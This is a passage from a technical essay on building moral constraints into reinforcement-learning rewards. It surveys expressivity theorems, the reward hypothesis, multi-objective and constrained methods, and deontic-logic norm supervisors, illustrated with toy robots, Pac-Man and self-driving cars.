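When a reward exists, the algorithm that computes it can be useful. Abel and colleagues tested this in a small grid with a goal and a fire, where 35% of moves slipped sideways, and chose two very cautious policies as the acceptable ones. Q-learning soon found one of them with the computed reward, but it learned slightly different behaviour with the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire.

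### When the environment changes

A reward that works in one environment may fail in another. In the proof of Abel and colleagues' Theorem 4.7, an agent starts in one of two rooms at random and should press button A in room 1 and button B in room 2. In the first environment, A means "stay" and B means "switch rooms", so an agent that behaves acceptably ends up in room 1. In the second environment, the effects are swapped, so it ends up in room 2. A reward for being in a particular room has to favour room 1 in the first environment and room 2 in the second, so no single reward works in both.

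However, this proof assumes that the reward depends only on the state. If the reward can depend on the action, giving 0 for the right button and −1 for the wrong one works in both environments, by the act-by-act result. This is a reason to penalise forbidden acts themselves rather than the states they usually lead to.

Abel and colleagues suspect that rewards for actions have similar failures, and Skalse and Abate prove that they do when a requirement concerns what is possible. In their example, a robot should always be *able* to return to its starting point. If the east door locks behind the robot in one building and the west door locks behind it in another, the robot has to avoid a different door in each. For each building, some reward expresses the requirement, but no single reward expresses it for all buildings. Rewarding the robot for actually returning would only make it go back and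 forth. Skalse and Abate sketch, but have not tested, a method in which the robot separately learns how well it could get back if it tried, and the reward depends on that estimate.

### Adding memory

The two-applicant proof no longer holds if the state records the first decision. The second application then has two possible states, one after an approval and one after a rejection. The designer gives a reward of 0 for either decision on the first applicant, 0 for repeating it on the second, and −1 for changing it. Both ways of treating the applicants equally now have a return of 0, and both ways of treating them unequally have a return of −0.9. The moral judge can now apply the requirement of equal treatment to each act separately.

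An early paper, *Rewarding Behaviors*, attaches rewards to logical formulas about the past and gives an algorithm that enlarges the state automatically. A more recent device is the reward machine, a small automaton that tracks relevant events and sets the reward accordingly. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), it holds just enough memory to turn a history-dependent reward into an ordinary one. For the two applicants, the machine must distinguish three conditions: no decision yet, first applicant approved, and first applicant rejected.

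Remembering past decisions makes the state larger. If applicants come in ten types and the system must be consistent within each type, it has to remember for each type whether it has approved, rejected or not yet seen one. That makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, and the system has to learn what to do in each. The designer also has to know what the system should remember. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel and colleagues suggest using their algorithms to detect when the state leaves out something the task needs, though this wouldn't identify what is missing.

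Memory also doesn't help if the two applicants never appear in the same history. Suppose each episode has only one applicant, who is equally likely to come from the north or the south of the city, and the system must treat both groups alike. The return is now an average over the two cases, and the same proof applies. The requirement compares what the system does with what it would have done for somebody else, but the record of an episode contains only what it did. The designer would have to join many episodes into a single long one so that the system can remember earlier applicants.

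### Using several rewards with minimum levels

Another remedy is to use several rewards instead of one and require the expected return of each to reach a minimum. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that this can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from the rest, provided that no acceptable policy matches an unacceptable one in how often it takes each action in each state.

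Equal treatment needs two rewards. The first gives 1 for approving the first applicant and −1/γ for approving the second, where dividing by γ cancels the discount. The second reward is the first with the signs reversed. Both have a minimum of 0:

| Policy | First return | Second return | Meets both minimums? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve both | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Reject both | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Approve only the first | 1 | −1 | no |
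| Approve only the second | −1 | 1 | no |

This approach needs no memory, and it also works for the applicants from north and south. In general, though, it may need as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies. The minimums also apply only to expected returns. A system that tosses a separate coin for each applicant has an expected return of 0 on both rewards, so it passes, although it treats the two applicants differently half the time. That may be tolerable if the aim is equal chances, but not if it is equal outcomes.

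In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of specifying an objective, including reward machines and several methods that use more than one reward. They conclude that none of them is both more expressive than the rest and easy to optimise with current methods. Reward machines and linear temporal logic, a language for stating conditions on whole histories, can each express tasks that the other cannot.

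### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything people mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out when this is true. They start from a person's preferences between histories and between gambles over histories. They prove that a Markov reward function, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, represents those preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. The theorem has a formal version in the proof checker Lean.

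| Axiom | What it requires | Example that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two gambles, one is at least as good as the other | Justice and mercy are incomparable |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing two gambles with the same third one doesn't change which is better | A duty to draw lots |
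| Continuity | If A is better than B and B better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | An absolute prohibition |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that step and is never negative | Treating two applicants alike |

The absolute prohibition causes such a failure. For the medicine robot, let A be a permissible delivery, B waiting, and C crossing the private room. Somebody who regards the ban as absolute thinks any chance of C, however small, makes setting out worse than waiting, so no mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. With a penalty of 100, a mixture with a 5.9% intrusion risk was exactly as good as B.

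Equal treatment makes approving the second applicant better than rejecting them if the first was approved, and worse if the first was rejected. This violates the fifth axiom, which allows a step added before two histories to shrink the difference between them but not to reverse it.

The first four axioms are the classic ones of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If preferences satisfy these four but not the fifth, a reward still exists, but it may depend on the whole history. Recording the past can therefore fix a failure of the fifth axiom but not of the others. It didn't help in the version with one applicant per episode because that version breaks independence. Bowling and colleagues also show that objectives with minimum levels can break both independence and continuity, which helps explain why Miura's method can express more than a single reward can.

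Attitudes to risk can also break the fifth axiom. A designer might think that a second intrusion in one day is far worse than the first, and so prefer one certain intrusion to an even chance of two or none. Skalse and Abate prove that if γ is at least 0.5 and two reward functions rank all histories in the same order, the returns of one are a rescaled and shifted version of the other's. The designer therefore cannot give the worst histories more weight without changing the ranking. Recording earlier intrusions in the state solves this, because the reward function can then penalize the second one more.

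Bowling and colleagues think their theorem neither confirms nor refutes the reward hypothesis. The theorem doesn't show that moral views that break an axiom are mistaken. Drawing lots for a hospital bed seems reasonable, and a designer who believes in it has more reason to doubt that the independence axiom applies than to give up the lottery.

### Whether every moral theory maximises something

Philosophers have a similar debate about consequentialism. In 1993 James Dreier suggested that any plausible rival theory could be rewritten as a demand for the best consequences, by counting whatever the theory treats as morally important as a consequence. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence. Philosophers call this consequentializing. In Douglas Portmore's version of the claim, every remotely plausible non-consequentialist theory has a consequentialist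 counterpart that gives the same verdict on every act.

Baumann divides consequentializing into two steps, both of which are already part of a moral reward function. The first is to count the act itself among its consequences, as a reward function does when it penalizes a forbidden act. The second is to let the value of an outcome depend on the agent. Otherwise, a theory that valued kept promises would require people to break one promise whenever this enabled others to keep two. Consequentializers therefore count an outcome as better relative to the person who keeps her promise in it. Reinforcement learning allows for this because each agent can have its own reward function.

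The theorems show the limits of this approach when the value has to come from a reward. A consequentializer can assign a value to an entire possible world, including its past, while the designer of a reward function has to put a number on each step, and a fixed rule adds the numbers up. A consequentializer can count unequal treatment of the two applicants as a bad outcome, but the designer can penalise it only after adding a record of the first decision to the state. A consequentializer can also express an absolute ban on murder by giving murder infinite negative value. If the reward function uses an infinite penalty, however, every policy with any chance of murder has the same return, so the agent cannot distinguish a tiny risk from a certainty.

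Even with their greater freedom, consequentializers haven't fully succeeded. Baumann notes that they need further technical devices to handle moral dilemmas, supererogation and the ban on breaking one promise now to keep more later, and that it is still unclear whether they can overcome every obstacle. He cites several sceptics, including Campbell Brown, Franz Dietrich and Christian List.

The method also works in reverse, by writing out a consequentialist theory's verdicts as a list of things to do and not to do. Shelly Kagan dismissed a similar procedure as producing a "shopping list", because it gives one instruction per case without explaining why any of them is right. Baumann concludes that verdicts alone may not determine which moral theory is correct. A reward of 0 for permissible acts and −1 for forbidden ones is a list of this kind, with an entry for every act in every state. It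 can reproduce the verdicts of many different theories, but only after somebody has worked them out.

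## Combining the moral reward with the task

When an agent has one reward for its task and another for morality, the policy that is best for one is often bad for the other. Researchers study such problems as multi-objective reinforcement learning. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, recommend keeping the rewards separate when values conflict. The designer still needs a rule for choosing among policies.

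Take the medicine robot again, with a 1% chance of straying into the private room at the start of the long route:

| Policy | Task return | Expected intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| Short route | 9.0 | 1 |
| Long route | 5.90 | 0.01 |
| Waiting | 0 | 0 |

Most people would probably want the robot to take the long route. Let T be the task return and M the moral return, which is −1 for each expected intrusion. There are four common ways to combine them:

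| Method | Rule | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Maximise T + wM | Takes the long route if w is between 3.13 and 590 |
| Strict priority | Maximise M, then use T to break ties | Waits forever |
| Cap on violations | Maximise T while expected violations stay at or below τ | With τ = 0.05, takes the long route on 96% of trips and the short one on 4% |
| Switching | At each step, follow one of two trained policies | Depends on what the switch can observe |

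### Finding the smallest weight that puts ethics first

A weighted sum is a penalty of adjustable size, so it has the same threshold problem as any other penalty. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) give an algorithm that calculates the threshold in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*.

The algorithm starts from a moral value such as civility, which consists of a set of norms and a score between −1 and 1 for each act. The norms determine a reward, R_N, which is −1 for each norm the agent violates by doing something prohibited or failing to do something obligatory. The scores determine a second reward, R_E, which equals the act's score if the act is praiseworthy and 0 otherwise. The moral reward is R_N + R_E.

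A policy is *ethical* if it never violates a norm and collects as much praise as any policy can. It is *ethical-optimal* if it also has the highest task return of all the ethical policies. The combined reward is R₀ + w(R_N + R_E), where R₀ is the task reward and w is the weight on the moral reward. The algorithm looks for the smallest w at which every policy that maximises the combined reward is ethical-optimal.

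Such a weight exists in any finite environment that has at least one ethical policy. Every unethical policy has a lower moral return than the ethical ones, so a large enough weight outweighs any advantage it has in the task. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so one weight is large enough for all of them. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's proof that a single reward cannot in general rank all policies by a strict priority, because here only the top of the ranking has to be correct.

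To find the smallest weight, the algorithm first computes the convex hull, which is the set of policies that are best for at least one choice of positive weights. If each policy is a point on a graph of task return against moral return, these policies lie on the outer edge. The algorithm then needs only two of them: the ethical-optimal policy, with returns T\* and M\*, and the policy with the next highest moral return, with returns T′ and M′. The weight has to exceed

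(T′ − T\*) / (M\* − M′)

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrate this with the public civility game. An agent on its way to a destination finds rubbish blocking its path, with another agent beside it. It can push the rubbish aside, which may hit the other agent, or take it to a bin, which is slower. The task reward is 20 for arriving and −1 for every other step. The moral reward is −1 for hitting the other agent and 1 for using the bin. Three policies are on the convex hull, and with the experiment's discount factor of 0.7, the number of steps each one takes follows from its task return:

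| Policy | Task return | Moral return | Steps | Best if the weight is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.67 | −0.50 | 4 | below 5.2 |
| Regimented | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5 or 6 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Ethical | 0.59 | 0.24 | 6 | above 7 |

The unethical policy pushes the rubbish aside regardless of who is there. The regimented policy never hits anyone but, judging by its returns, uses the bin only half the time. The ethical policy always uses the bin. The weight must exceed (1.43 − 0.59) / (0.24 − 0.12) = 7, so 7.1 is enough.

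*Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper by Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, uses the same game with moral rewards of 10 and −10, which puts the threshold at 0.7. With a weight of 0.71, a Q-learning agent settled on the ethical policy in fewer than 1,500 episodes. The 2022 article reduced the moral rewards to 1 and −1 but still gives 0.71 as the weight used for training. At the new scale, that weight would make the unethical policy the best one.

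The algorithm avoids such mismatches by recalculating the weight for each environment, but this requires a complete model of the environment. Computing the hull also yields the ethical-optimal policy, so in an environment small enough for the algorithm, the agent has no real need to learn. In a larger environment, the theorem still guarantees that some weight works, but the designer has to guess it.

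The definition of an ethical policy is also demanding. The regimented policy breaks no norm, so it would be acceptable if only permissibility mattered, but the definition counts it as unethical because it collects less praise than it could. This makes supererogatory acts compulsory. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues concede that the definition may seem too restrictive, but say that the guarantee requires it.

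The guarantee also fails if the most praiseworthy policy breaks a norm. Suppose the agent can bin one piece of rubbish without hurting anybody, or three by hitting somebody on the way. Ignoring discounting, the moral return is 1 in the first case and 3 − 1 = 2 in the second. A larger weight on ethics makes the agent more likely to hit somebody, because the moral reward itself is higher for doing so. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that an ethical policy exists. They also exclude contradictory norms, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that a true dilemma has good arguments on every side, so a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person would.

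For the medicine robot, only waiting counts as ethical, so the algorithm would return a weight just above 590. But any weight between 3.13 and 590 would have got the medicine delivered.

### Strict priority and ordered values

A weight chosen this way gives ethics strict priority over the task. This kind of priority is called lexicographic, after the way a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters are the same. The designer doesn't have to decide how much medicine would justify an intrusion. However, the task affects the robot's choice only when two options have exactly the same moral return, which is rare in a world with small risks. If one route had a 1% risk of intrusion and another had a 1.01% risk, the robot would choose the first even if it took ten times as long. The designer could treat differences in moral return below some threshold as ties, but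 would then have to choose the threshold.

Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) extend the method to several ranked values in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, published in *Artificial Intelligence*. They combine multi-objective reinforcement learning with linear programming. In their main example, a self-driving car has to respect safety, achievement and comfort, where achievement is the car's own task. The car learns different behaviour when the order of the values changes.

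A simplified case with invented returns shows why the order matters and why several weights are harder to set than one:

| Policy | Safety | Achievement | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive fast and brake hard | 0 | 5 | −3 |
| Drive gently | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| Jump the lights | −1 | 9 | −1 |

If the order of priority is safety, comfort, achievement, the car should drive gently. If achievement comes before comfort, it should drive fast and brake hard. With the weight on achievement set to 1, gentle driving is best if the weight on comfort is above 1 and the weight on safety is above 6. Fast driving is best if the weight on comfort is below 1 and the weight on safety is more than 4 plus twice the weight on comfort. The designer can't set the weights one at a time, because the safety weight needed may depend on the comfort weight. Each rival policy adds another linear inequality, so the designer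 can use linear programming to find the weights.

Knoks and Slavkovik welcome the separate rewards, because different rewards can stand for different kinds of moral reasons. They object that a fixed ranking gives each value the same relative importance in every situation. If you can save a drowning child only by breaking a promise to meet a friend for dinner, the child's welfare matters more than the promise. In other situations, a promise may matter more than somebody's welfare.

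Designers could put the context into the rewards by splitting welfare into serious harm and minor inconvenience, then ranking serious harm first, promises second and minor inconvenience third. The agent would then break the dinner promise to save the child but not to spare somebody a short walk. This works for cases a designer has thought of, but the designer then has to weigh reasons when defining the values rather than when ranking them. It also leaves a sharp boundary, since the smallest risk of anything that counts as serious harm would outweigh any number of promises.

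Knoks and Slavkovik also object to treating achievement as a moral value. As they describe the framework, achievement can never rank first but can rank above another value. They think achievement is a matter of self-interest, so an agent that ranks it above comfort sometimes puts its task ahead of morality. If achievement always ranked last, the agent would choose the most useful of the morally best policies.

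This objection seems weaker to me. Few people think a car must give the smoothest possible ride however late that makes it. Morality usually leaves room for people's own projects once they have met their obligations, which is why some good acts are optional. In the civility game, ranking praise above the task makes every good act compulsory, so the agent has to use the bin whenever it can. A designer could instead rank the norms first, the task second and praise third, but then the agent would do a praiseworthy act only if it caused no delay at all.

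### Putting a limit on expected violations

A third approach, called a constrained Markov decision process, is to maximise the task return while keeping expected violations below a limit. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues object that this framework can't express an ordering of objectives. A designer can still get the policies that such an ordering would produce by first computing the best achievable moral return and then requiring it as a minimum.

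A limit above zero lets a robot do its task despite a small risk. With a limit of 0.05, the medicine robot can set out, because the long route has only 0.01 expected intrusions. But the best policy then uses the rest of the allowance by deliberately taking the short route on about 4% of trips. No weighted sum makes this mixture the only best policy, because both routes are equally good at a weight of 3.13 and one of them is better at any other weight. The designer probably meant the limit to allow for accidents, but the formula counts an intrusion the same way whether it comes from an accident or a deliberate shortcut.

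In *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021), Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein apply constraints to a simulated self-driving car. They keep ethics out of the reward function because small changes to that function can greatly change behaviour, and because combining ethics with the task reward requires converting between things that have no common measure. Their planner chooses the policy with the highest task return among those that satisfy a moral principle. They write the principle as a constraint on how often the car takes each action in each state, so linear programming can find that policy.

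They built three kinds of constraint, each a simplified version of an ethical theory:

- **Divine command theory:** the car must have no chance of entering a forbidden state, such as driving above the speed limit.
- **Prima facie duties,** which can conflict and outweigh one another: the expected total penalty for neglecting duties must stay within a limit. The car neglects smooth operation by driving slowly when there are few pedestrians, and careful operation by speeding or by driving at normal speed when there are many.
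- **Virtue ethics:** in each state, the car may only do something that a moral exemplar has done there.

Svegliato and colleagues define the "price of morality" as the largest loss of task value that a constraint causes in any state. They report it as a percentage of the value of the best unconstrained policy. On three trips through a simulated city, the losses were:

| Constraint | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
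|---|---|---|---|
| Divine command: no speeding | 14.55% | 15.33% | 20.12% |
| The same, and no normal speed among many pedestrians | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Duties, limit 3 | 16.07% | 16.52% | 24.30% |
| Duties, limit 6 | 11.96% | 11.80% | 21.37% |
| Duties, limit 9 | 7.91% | 7.15% | 18.87% |
| Virtue: cautious driving | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| The same, and avoiding highways and busy places | 40.89% | 94.43% | 30.28% |

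The task reward depends on travel time, so a loss of 94% means the trip took roughly twice as long. The stricter divine command constraint and the cautious version of virtue ethics have identical losses, presumably because they allow the same speeds. In these simulations, the details of each constraint mattered more than the theory it came from.

Like the medicine robot, the car used up its allowance. With a limit of 9, it chose at random between normal speed and speeding when the first road had few pedestrians. Like Miura's minimum levels, the limit applies only to expected totals, so a car that drove carefully 99 times and very dangerously once could still pass. If no policy satisfies the constraint, the planner finds no solution. Svegliato and colleagues say the developer should then reconsider the moral implications of the system, and may change the model or the constraint if that is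 safe.

They also compared constraints with rewards in a user study with seven experts in planning and robotics. Each expert had to make the car obey the same rules twice, once by editing its reward function and once by defining duties and a limit on expected violations. The rules allowed at most one expected violation of a milder kind and banned speeding among many pedestrians. With the constraint, every expert produced an optimal policy with exactly one violation, in 24 minutes on average. With the reward function, they needed 45 minutes, and most of the policies either broke the rules or were slower than necessary. The task suited the constraint, since the main rule was itself a limit of this kind. Still, the study is direct evidence that specialists find it hard to turn even a precisely stated rule into a reward.

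### Switching between two trained policies

The fourth approach trains one policy for the task and another for good behaviour, and adds a component that chooses between them at each step. In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018), Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues tested this in Pac-Man and declared eating ghosts to be wrong. The work appeared in a journal track in 2019 as *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration*. The player earns 10 points for each dot, 500 for clearing the maze and 200 for eating a ghost, which is possible only for a short time after swallowing a special capsule. The player loses 500 points if a ghost catches it and 1 point for each step.

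The agent had to learn this rule from examples by inverse reinforcement learning, a method that looks for a reward function under which the observed behaviour would be best. In place of human players, the researchers used an agent that they had trained with a penalty of 1,000 for each ghost eaten, and made it move at random 3% of the time to imitate human error. From 100 demonstrations, the method learned these weights, shown here beside those it learned from a player without the rule:

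| Event | Game reward | Learned without the rule | Learned with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | 10 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Clearing the maze | 500 | 0.139 | 0.055 |
| Eating a ghost | 200 | 0.282 | −0.971 |
| Being caught | −500 | −0.949 | −0.234 |

A policy trained on the weights learned with the rule scored 1,268.52 on average and ate 0.03 ghosts per game. The policy trained on the ordinary game rewards scored 1,675.86. To choose between the two, the researchers trained a switch that scores each step as

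λ[r_C + γV_C(s′)] + (1 − λ)[r_R + γV_R(s′)]

where r_C is the learned reward, r_R is the game reward, and V_C and V_R are the values of the next state under the two policies. The setting λ runs from 0, where only the game matters, to 1, where only the learned reward does.

The agent ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or below, and almost none when it was above 0.22. A rough calculation explains this threshold. The researchers rescaled the learned weights to match the size of the game rewards, which makes eating a ghost worth about −930. On immediate rewards alone, the gain of 200 outweighs this loss when λ is below 0.18. The true threshold is a little higher, probably because the formula also includes the value of the next state. So the switch hasn't removed the trade-off between points and ghosts, and a designer who sets λ slightly too low gets an agent that breaks the rule.

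At moderate settings, the agent used the well-behaved policy while it could eat a ghost and the game policy the rest of the time. The main advantage of switching is that an observer can see which policy the agent is using. Switching isn't necessary for the good behaviour, since *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) obtained the same behaviour with two other multi-objective methods, one of them Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' weighted sum.

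Switching works well in Pac-Man because the danger is easy to detect. Apart from a constant, the switch's only input was the distance to the nearest edible ghost. Suppose the medicine robot's task policy leads it into a lobby that locks behind it, where the only way out is through the private room. Unless the switch can detect the lock, it will hand over to the moral policy too late, when the robot can only intrude or stay where it is. The formula has a related weakness because V_C assumes that the agent will follow the well-behaved policy from the next state on, and V_R assumes that it will follow the game policy, but an agent that keeps switching doesn't stay with either policy.

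Knoks and Slavkovik object that this design contains no moral reward. The weights learned from demonstrations under the rule penalise being caught as well as eating ghosts, and they reward clearing the maze. Because these weights reflect both the demonstrators' skill at the game and their respect for the rule, a low score doesn't mean that the agent did anything wrong. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that there is no principled basis for calling the agent's behaviour moral or immoral.

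Noothigattu and colleagues did have a separate standard, since they counted ghosts eaten as well as points. But they could do this only because they had chosen the rule themselves. They note that designers in real settings would not know the exact constraints and would have to learn them from people.

Subtracting the weights learned without the rule from those learned with it may recover the moral part. Inverse reinforcement learning doesn't fix the scale of the weights, so they must be rescaled first. Otherwise, the subtraction would leave a bonus of 0.71 for being caught. Multiplying the weights learned with the rule by 4.05 makes the weight for being caught the same in both sets. The subtraction then leaves −4.21 for eating a ghost and less than 0.1 for everything else, which is close to a pure moral reward. But this method requires demonstrations from players who ignore the rule, and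 it assumes that being caught is equally bad for both kinds of player.

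## Deriving the reward from written norms

So far, the designer has always known which acts are forbidden. The designer can mark the forbidden step by hand for a rule like "stay out of the private room", but most rulebooks are harder to apply. A traffic code may forbid drivers to proceed at a red light but permit them to turn right if it is safe. A person understands that turning right is a way of proceeding and that "safe" rules out hitting anything, but a program must have both spelled out. Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, observes that earlier attempts at ethical reinforcement learning handled small sets of consistent obligations and prohibitions but largely neglected more complicated norms. Neufeld instead writes the norms in a formal logic and uses a theorem prover to determine when the agent has broken one.

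### Norms, definitions and exceptions

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. It writes O(p | q) for "p is obligatory if q", F(p | q) for "p is forbidden if q" and P(p | q) for "p is permitted if q". Norms of this kind are called regulative. Constitutive norms supply the definitions, by stating that one thing counts as another. The traffic example needs both kinds:

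- F(proceed | red light)
- P(turn right | red light and safe)
- Turning right counts as proceeding.
- Moving within one metre of another object counts as unsafe.

These norms make a safe right turn on red both forbidden and permitted. Ordinary logic can't resolve this conflict, because adding a premise never cancels a conclusion. Defeasible logic resolves it with defeasible rules, which hold only if nothing defeats them. An explicit permission acts as a defeater, which lifts the ban on turning right without creating a duty to turn. When two defeasible rules conflict, the designer can state which has priority.

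### Letting a theorem prover assign the penalty

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* uses this logic during training, through a component called the normative supervisor. Suppose the medicine robot is at the door of a private room and the occupant has invited it in. The supervisor handles each action as follows:

1. It translates the state into facts, such as "at the door of a private room" and "invited".
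2. It adds the norms, along with strict rules saying that the robot can take only one action at a time. A duty to take one action therefore forbids all the others.
3. A theorem prover checks whether these premises imply that the robot's action is forbidden.
4. If they do, the robot receives a fixed penalty. Otherwise it receives 0.

The invitation defeats the ban, so entering is penalized only when there is no invitation. The supervisor doesn't need information about where actions lead, and the prover's running time grows only linearly with the size of the theory.

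The penalties form a separate reward with its own value estimates. The paper combines this reward with the task reward through either a weighted sum or thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, which gives the penalties strict priority.

The first tests used a 5 × 3 Pac-Man grid with one ghost. The norms didn't mention eating ghosts directly. They required Pac-Man to be benevolent, stated that eating a person is not benevolent, and added that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. The agents trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games:

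| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning without norms | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Penalties, combined in either way | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| The same, with permission to eat blue ghosts | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |

Both ways of combining the rewards led to the same policy, which still ate a ghost in about one game in seven. Adding a norm that permits eating blue ghosts restored exactly the behaviour of the agent without norms. Nobody had to edit the reward function, because the prover stopped deriving a ban.

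In a larger maze with two ghosts, the weighted sum reduced the number of ghosts eaten from 1.67 to 0.03 per game. The lexicographic agent stayed at its starting position, where it could not break a norm, just as the medicine robot waits forever under strict priority.

### Why the size of the penalty drops out

The paper proves that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies count as ethical. If every violation has the same penalty, doubling it doubles the expected penalty of every policy and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The tests all used a penalty of −1, so only the proof supports this result.

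The lexicographic method inherits this property because it compares penalties only with other penalties. When the medicine robot has no risk of straying, the long route has a penalty of 0 and the short one has a negative penalty, so the robot takes the long route whether the penalty for an intrusion has a magnitude of 0.01 or 1,000.

In a plain sum, penalties directly offset task rewards, so the penalty still has to exceed the robot's threshold of 3.10. In a weighted sum, the weight times the penalty has to exceed that threshold. With a weight of 4, a penalty of 1 keeps the robot out of the room, but a penalty of 0.5 doesn't.

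The proof also assumes that all violations carry the same penalty. If some violations are worse than others, the ratio between their penalties affects the ranking, even when the moral reward is entirely separate from the task.

### Duties that begin with a violation

Some obligations apply only after the agent has broken another norm. Deontic logicians call them contrary-to-duty obligations. An example is "do not enter the private room; if you enter, leave at once". Suppose the robot at the door can stay out, pass straight through, or enter and stop, and each of these is a single action:

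| Action | Norms broken | Flat penalty | Penalty per norm broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | none | 0 | 0 |
| Pass straight through | the ban on entering | −1 | −1 |
| Enter and stop | the ban and the duty to leave | −1 | −2 |

Now suppose a trolley rolls towards the robot, forcing it into the room. If the room contains a charger worth a small task reward, a robot with the flat penalty will stop to charge. Raising the penalty to 100 doesn't change this, because the robot would incur the same penalty whether it passed through or stopped.

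The supervisor treats the two actions alike for two reasons. Its facts describe only the state before the robot acts, so they don't include the violation that triggers the duty to leave. The designer can fix this by adding the chosen action to the facts. But the robot can take only one action, so the duty to stay out strictly forbids both ways of entering, and this prohibition overrides the defeasible duty to leave at once.

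A flat penalty works if entering and leaving are separate steps. The state then records that the robot is inside, so the supervisor can penalise each step on which it fails to leave. With a discount factor of 0.9, entering and then leaving immediately gives a return of −1, while staying for two extra steps gives −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71. A duty to apologise later is harder, because the state must record the intrusion after the robot has left.

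The paper suggests grading penalties by how much of the normative system an action violates, but leaves open whether an agent can learn such cases from graded penalties alone. Neufeld later developed a version of the method that counts violations. Counting distinguishes passing through from stopping, but it also penalizes two trivial violations more than one serious one, and splitting a norm in two doubles its penalty. The designer can weight each norm instead, but then the size of the penalties matters again.

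Conflicts between norms raise a similar problem. Suppose a driver must obey the speed limit but ought to speed when taking a dying child to hospital. If the second norm has priority, the supervisor treats speeding as fully compliant and gives no penalty. This seems right when the driver did nothing to cause the emergency. But if a robot promises to be in two places at once, the designer may want to penalize it whichever promise it breaks, so that it learns not to make conflicting promises. The reward would then have to depend on how the conflict arose, and the paper leaves this distinction to future research.

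A fixed ranking of duties may not be enough either. Neufeld illustrates this with Isaac Asimov's story *Runaround*, in which a robot on Mercury is told to fetch selenium from a dangerous place. Its duty to obey ranks above its duty to protect itself, but the command was given without much emphasis and the robot is unusually expensive, so the two duties balance and the robot endlessly circles the selenium. To reflect such circumstances, a reward would need weights that change from case to case.

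### Keeping the obligation out of the reward

In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) reward only the agent's mission and express its obligation as a logical formula, with no penalty for violations. For a home-care robot, the mission might be to help with medication, a shower and breakfast as quickly as possible. The household might also expect the shower to come before breakfast and breakfast before medication, except on fasting days. Makarova and Abbas argue that it is easy to reward speed but hard to design a reward that also respects these expectations.

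Their formulas constrain the probability of whole sequences of events, such as "with probability at least 0.85, avoid the hazard until you reach the goal". The algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the formula. In each state in turn, it calculates the chance of success after each action, discards those below the required level, and switches to the remaining action with the highest mission value if this is an improvement. It stops when no single change improves the policy.

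Makarova and Abbas present a proof that the resulting policy satisfies the formula and that no permitted change in a single state would improve it. However, the published algorithm checks the probability from the state where it changes the action, but the obligation applies to the probability from the start. Suppose the medicine robot must succeed with probability at least 0.9 and has a 10% chance of getting stuck before it reaches a junction. From the junction, a slow route always succeeds and a fast one succeeds 90% of the time. The algorithm would accept the fast route because its 0.9 chance of success from the junction meets the requirement, but the probability from the start would fall to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

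The tests used two small environments, with four and six states, so that the researchers could find the best policy by checking every possibility. The algorithm found the best policy in the smaller environment. In the larger one, it got stuck on a policy worth 26.03 when the best was worth 78.71. Letting the algorithm choose actions at random some of the time helped, but for the formula about avoiding a hazard, even at the best setting it found the best policy in only 42 of 100 runs. Makarova and Abbas leave three problems open: guaranteeing the best policy, handling conflicting norms, and dealing with environments the agent can only partly observe.

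With this method, the designer chooses a required probability instead of a penalty. Makarova and Abbas say that engineers often derive such figures from the failure rates of components and a wider safety case. This may work for collisions, but it's less clear what would justify a figure for intrusions on privacy.

### When the parties disagree about an exception

The normative supervisor relies on norms and exceptions that somebody has already settled. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* replaces this single set of norms with models of several stakeholders, and the arguments in these models determine whether a norm applies. In its main example, a norm forbids a self-driving taxi from stopping on the road. The taxi company's model contains the argument that taxis are an exception, and the police's model contains the counterargument that the exception lapses if there is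 a parking space nearby.

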